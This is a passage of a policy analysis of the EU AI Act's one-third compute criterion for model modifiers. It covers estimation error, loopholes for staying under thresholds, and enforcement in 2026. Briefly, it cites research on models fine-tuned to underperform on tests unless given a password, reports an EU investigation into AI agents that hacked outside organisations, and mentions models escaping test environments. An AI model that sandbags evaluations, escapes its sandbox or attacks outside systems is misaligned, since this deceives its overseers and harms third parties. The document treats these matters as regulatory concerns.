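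The uncertainty is larger when the firm also has to estimate the original model's compute. If the modification used 30% more compute than estimated and the original model used 30% less, the real share is 1.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.9, times the calculated one. If the errors can run in either direction, a calculated share of 33% could mean a real share anywhere from 18% to 62%.

A firm can't use the margin of error to lower its estimate. The estimate must be accurate in the provider's "best judgement", so a firm that calculates 36% from its token counts can't honestly report 30%. But the Guidelines don't explain what a firm should do when its range of error includes the threshold. A cautious firm that knows the original model's training compute would treat any estimate above about 26% as a possible crossing, because the true figure could be 33%.

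The Commission expects providers to document how they estimated compute, including their assumptions and uncertainties. But a firm that estimates it used 30% of the original model's training compute doesn't count itself as a provider, so this expectation probably doesn't cover the firms whose estimates most need checking. They would be wise to keep records anyway, including chip-hours, measured chip speeds, the source of the figure for the original model, the number of tokens they trained on, and the number they generated and discarded. For a dense model trained on ordinary text, the token counts alone give the share of the original compute.

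### Ways to stay below the thresholds

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) and *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describe how companies might avoid compute thresholds while obeying the letter of the law. Both appeared before the Guidelines. The first examines compute thresholds in EU and US law, while the second covers ways around the AI Act as a whole and discusses the 10^25 threshold only briefly. Several of the methods they describe would also help a company that modifies a model avoid the one-third criterion.

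| Method | Effect | Do the counting rules deal with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | A new model can match a larger one with up to about 10 times less compute | Partly. Generating private training data counts toward the cumulative total, but training the larger model doesn't |
| Using a trained model as a tutor in reinforcement learning | The new model can learn in about a tenth of the steps | Only if the new model starts from the old one's weights |
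| Adding new parameters to a trained model | Saves 20% to 76% of the compute of training from scratch | Mostly. The compute behind the old weights counts toward 10^25 |
| Spending more compute on each answer | 100 to 1,000 times more can replace roughly 100 times more training | No |
| Giving parts of the work to contractors | Each contractor's share looks small | Yes. Work done on a company's behalf counts as the company's own |
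| Passing the model through independent firms | Each firm stays below one third | Not clearly |
| Training on many scattered devices | Nobody may have a full record | In principle, since every operation counts, but the evidence may be missing |

Adding parameters is a poor way to avoid the one-third criterion, because training a larger model takes more compute per token. A firm that expands the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier table to 140 billion parameters and trains all of them reaches the threshold after 2.5 trillion tokens instead of 5 trillion.

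Distillation is more useful to a firm that wants to avoid Article 55. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a model above the threshold, never releases it, and uses it to train a smaller model for sale. A modifier could do the same by heavily retraining a systemic-risk model, keeping the result in-house, and selling only a small model distilled from it, which could stay far below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission may still be able to apply Article 55 to the in-house model, because it considers a model to be on the market if internal processes essential to a product for outsiders depend on it. Producing the small model's training data is arguably such a process.

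Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two remedies. Regulators could cover any distilled model whose teacher was above the threshold, or apply a threshold ten times lower, which in the EU would be 10^24 FLOP. The Guidelines do neither, and may have added a loophole by excluding the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. The Commission's reason is that developers may not recognise such data, which doesn't apply to data a firm generated itself. But on a literal reading, a firm could generate a trillion tokens, post them online and leave the compute used to generate them out of its total.

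It is easier to prevent a single firm from splitting up its own training. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning toward a US threshold, since revoked, if the fine-tuning exceeded 15% of the original compute "in one instance or in the aggregate". Similar wording in the Guidelines would settle whether a firm must add up its successive changes.

The 15% figure is less convincing as an alternative to one third. It comes from a calculation that 14.4% more compute lowers a model's error by 2%, which is treated as the smallest reliably detectable improvement. But the scaling law behind this calculation describes models that grow along with their training data, and fine-tuning usually leaves a model's size unchanged.

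Companies could manipulate capability tests too. Yew and colleagues warn that developers might choose benchmarks that make a model look weak, and they cite research in which fine-tuned models underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. A large training run leaves invoices and logs, whereas a deliberately poor test result may leave no trace outside the company. The Commission's case for using compute is therefore stronger when compute is compared with these tests than when it is judged alone.

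### When the original figure is missing

To calculate its share, a modifier needs the original model's compute, and Pistillo and Villalobos note that estimates for many models aren't public. Annex XI of the Act requires providers to record their training compute in the documentation they keep for the AI Office. Annex XII, which lists what they must tell companies that build on their models, doesn't include compute. Developers of free and open-source models below the systemic-risk tier don't have to keep either set of documents. So the AI Office can demand a closed model's compute figure that the modifier can't get, and some open models may have no official record of their compute.

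If the modifier can't estimate the figure either, the much lower fallback threshold applies. A firm that added 5 × 10^24 FLOP to the 400-billion-parameter model would be a provider under the fallback. If the developer had published its total training compute, the firm would know it had added only 14%, which is less than one-third. An original developer can therefore impose duties on its customers by not publishing that total.

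A modifier will usually prefer to estimate the original model's training compute, and a high estimate works in its favour because it raises the threshold. If it guesses that the original developer used 30 trillion tokens when the true number was 15 trillion, its threshold doubles. Such mistakes can be honest. Epoch AI's researchers make these estimates professionally, yet their figure for the compute used in the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek's R1-Zero seems to have been nearly 40 times too high. The AI Office could check a modifier's estimate with the original provider if that company kept a record and is willing to answer.

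### Finding modifiers that don't come forward

Hugging Face listed more than a million models at the end of 2024, including over 80,000 modified versions of Llama, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for every 2,200 of those Llama versions.

The one-third criterion makes this search much more manageable, because hardly any of those versions could have used enough compute. Fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model with more than 10^24 FLOP by then. The AI Office can concentrate on companies with access to very large numbers of chips, while under the critics' tests any of the 80,000 versions might matter. But the Act doesn't require cloud companies to report large training runs, so the Office has to learn about them in other ways:

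- **The scientific panel.** The independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model that seems to meet the conditions for systemic risk. The panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Its members can follow technical reports and benchmark results, but unpublished compute figures are as hidden from them as from anyone else.
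- **Complaints.** Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider, and must give reasons. The AI Office also has a complaint tool for the general public and a separate one for whistleblowers, as 高 (2026) describes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.
- **Information requests.** The Commission can demand documents and further information under Article 91, and fine a provider for misleading answers.

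Outsiders can sometimes work out which model a product came from, as users did with Composer 2, but they can't see how much training the company added. An engineer who ran the training would know roughly how many chips it used, so the whistleblower tool may be the most useful of these for enforcing a compute threshold.

Article 91 lets the Commission request information from the provider of a model, but a modifier could reply that it isn't a provider, and the Commission might need the training records it is requesting to prove otherwise. It could start with evidence from the original provider, public statements or a whistleblower. If customers fine-tune a closed model through a hosted service, the original provider may have the records itself.

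### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and order a provider to recall a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models before release and restrict their access to the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with a worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover.

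Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider only for intentional or negligent conduct. A modifier that made a careful estimate but wrongly concluded that it was below the threshold would probably escape a fine, though it would still have to meet a provider's duties. Records of the estimate would help show that it was careful, which is another reason to keep them.

On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which included extra questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 providers received a request, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and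 that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, didn't name the companies.

The best-known cases so far concern original developers. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The Commission has since asked both companies further questions, including how they changed their risk assessments afterwards.

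Lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches, including whether it covers models that escape from a test environment, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction*. The answer could also affect companies that modify models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A company that had heavily retrained a model and was still testing it internally might therefore argue that it had no duties yet.

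None of these accounts mentions a modifier that has notified the Commission, answered its questions or had a model designated. A modifier could be among the 30 or more companies that received requests, since the full list isn't public. Modifiers may also not have come forward because hardly any have crossed the threshold, as the Commission expected. But the public record would look the same if more had crossed it and gone undetected.

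Some campaigners think the EU relies too much on what companies report about themselves. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about compute and test results. To cover modifiers, the EU would also have to be able to check companies that claim not to be providers.

The accounts of enforcement also don't mention a new version of the Guidelines or a change to the 10^25 threshold, though this is weak evidence because revisions aren't their subject. The 2026 amendment of the Act didn't change the threshold, but the Commission can do so through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation. If it raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the fallback for modifiers of systemic-risk models would automatically rise to 3.3 × 10^25, because the Guidelines define it as a third of the threshold.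 A modifier that knew the original model's compute would still have to compare its own compute with a third of the original model's.
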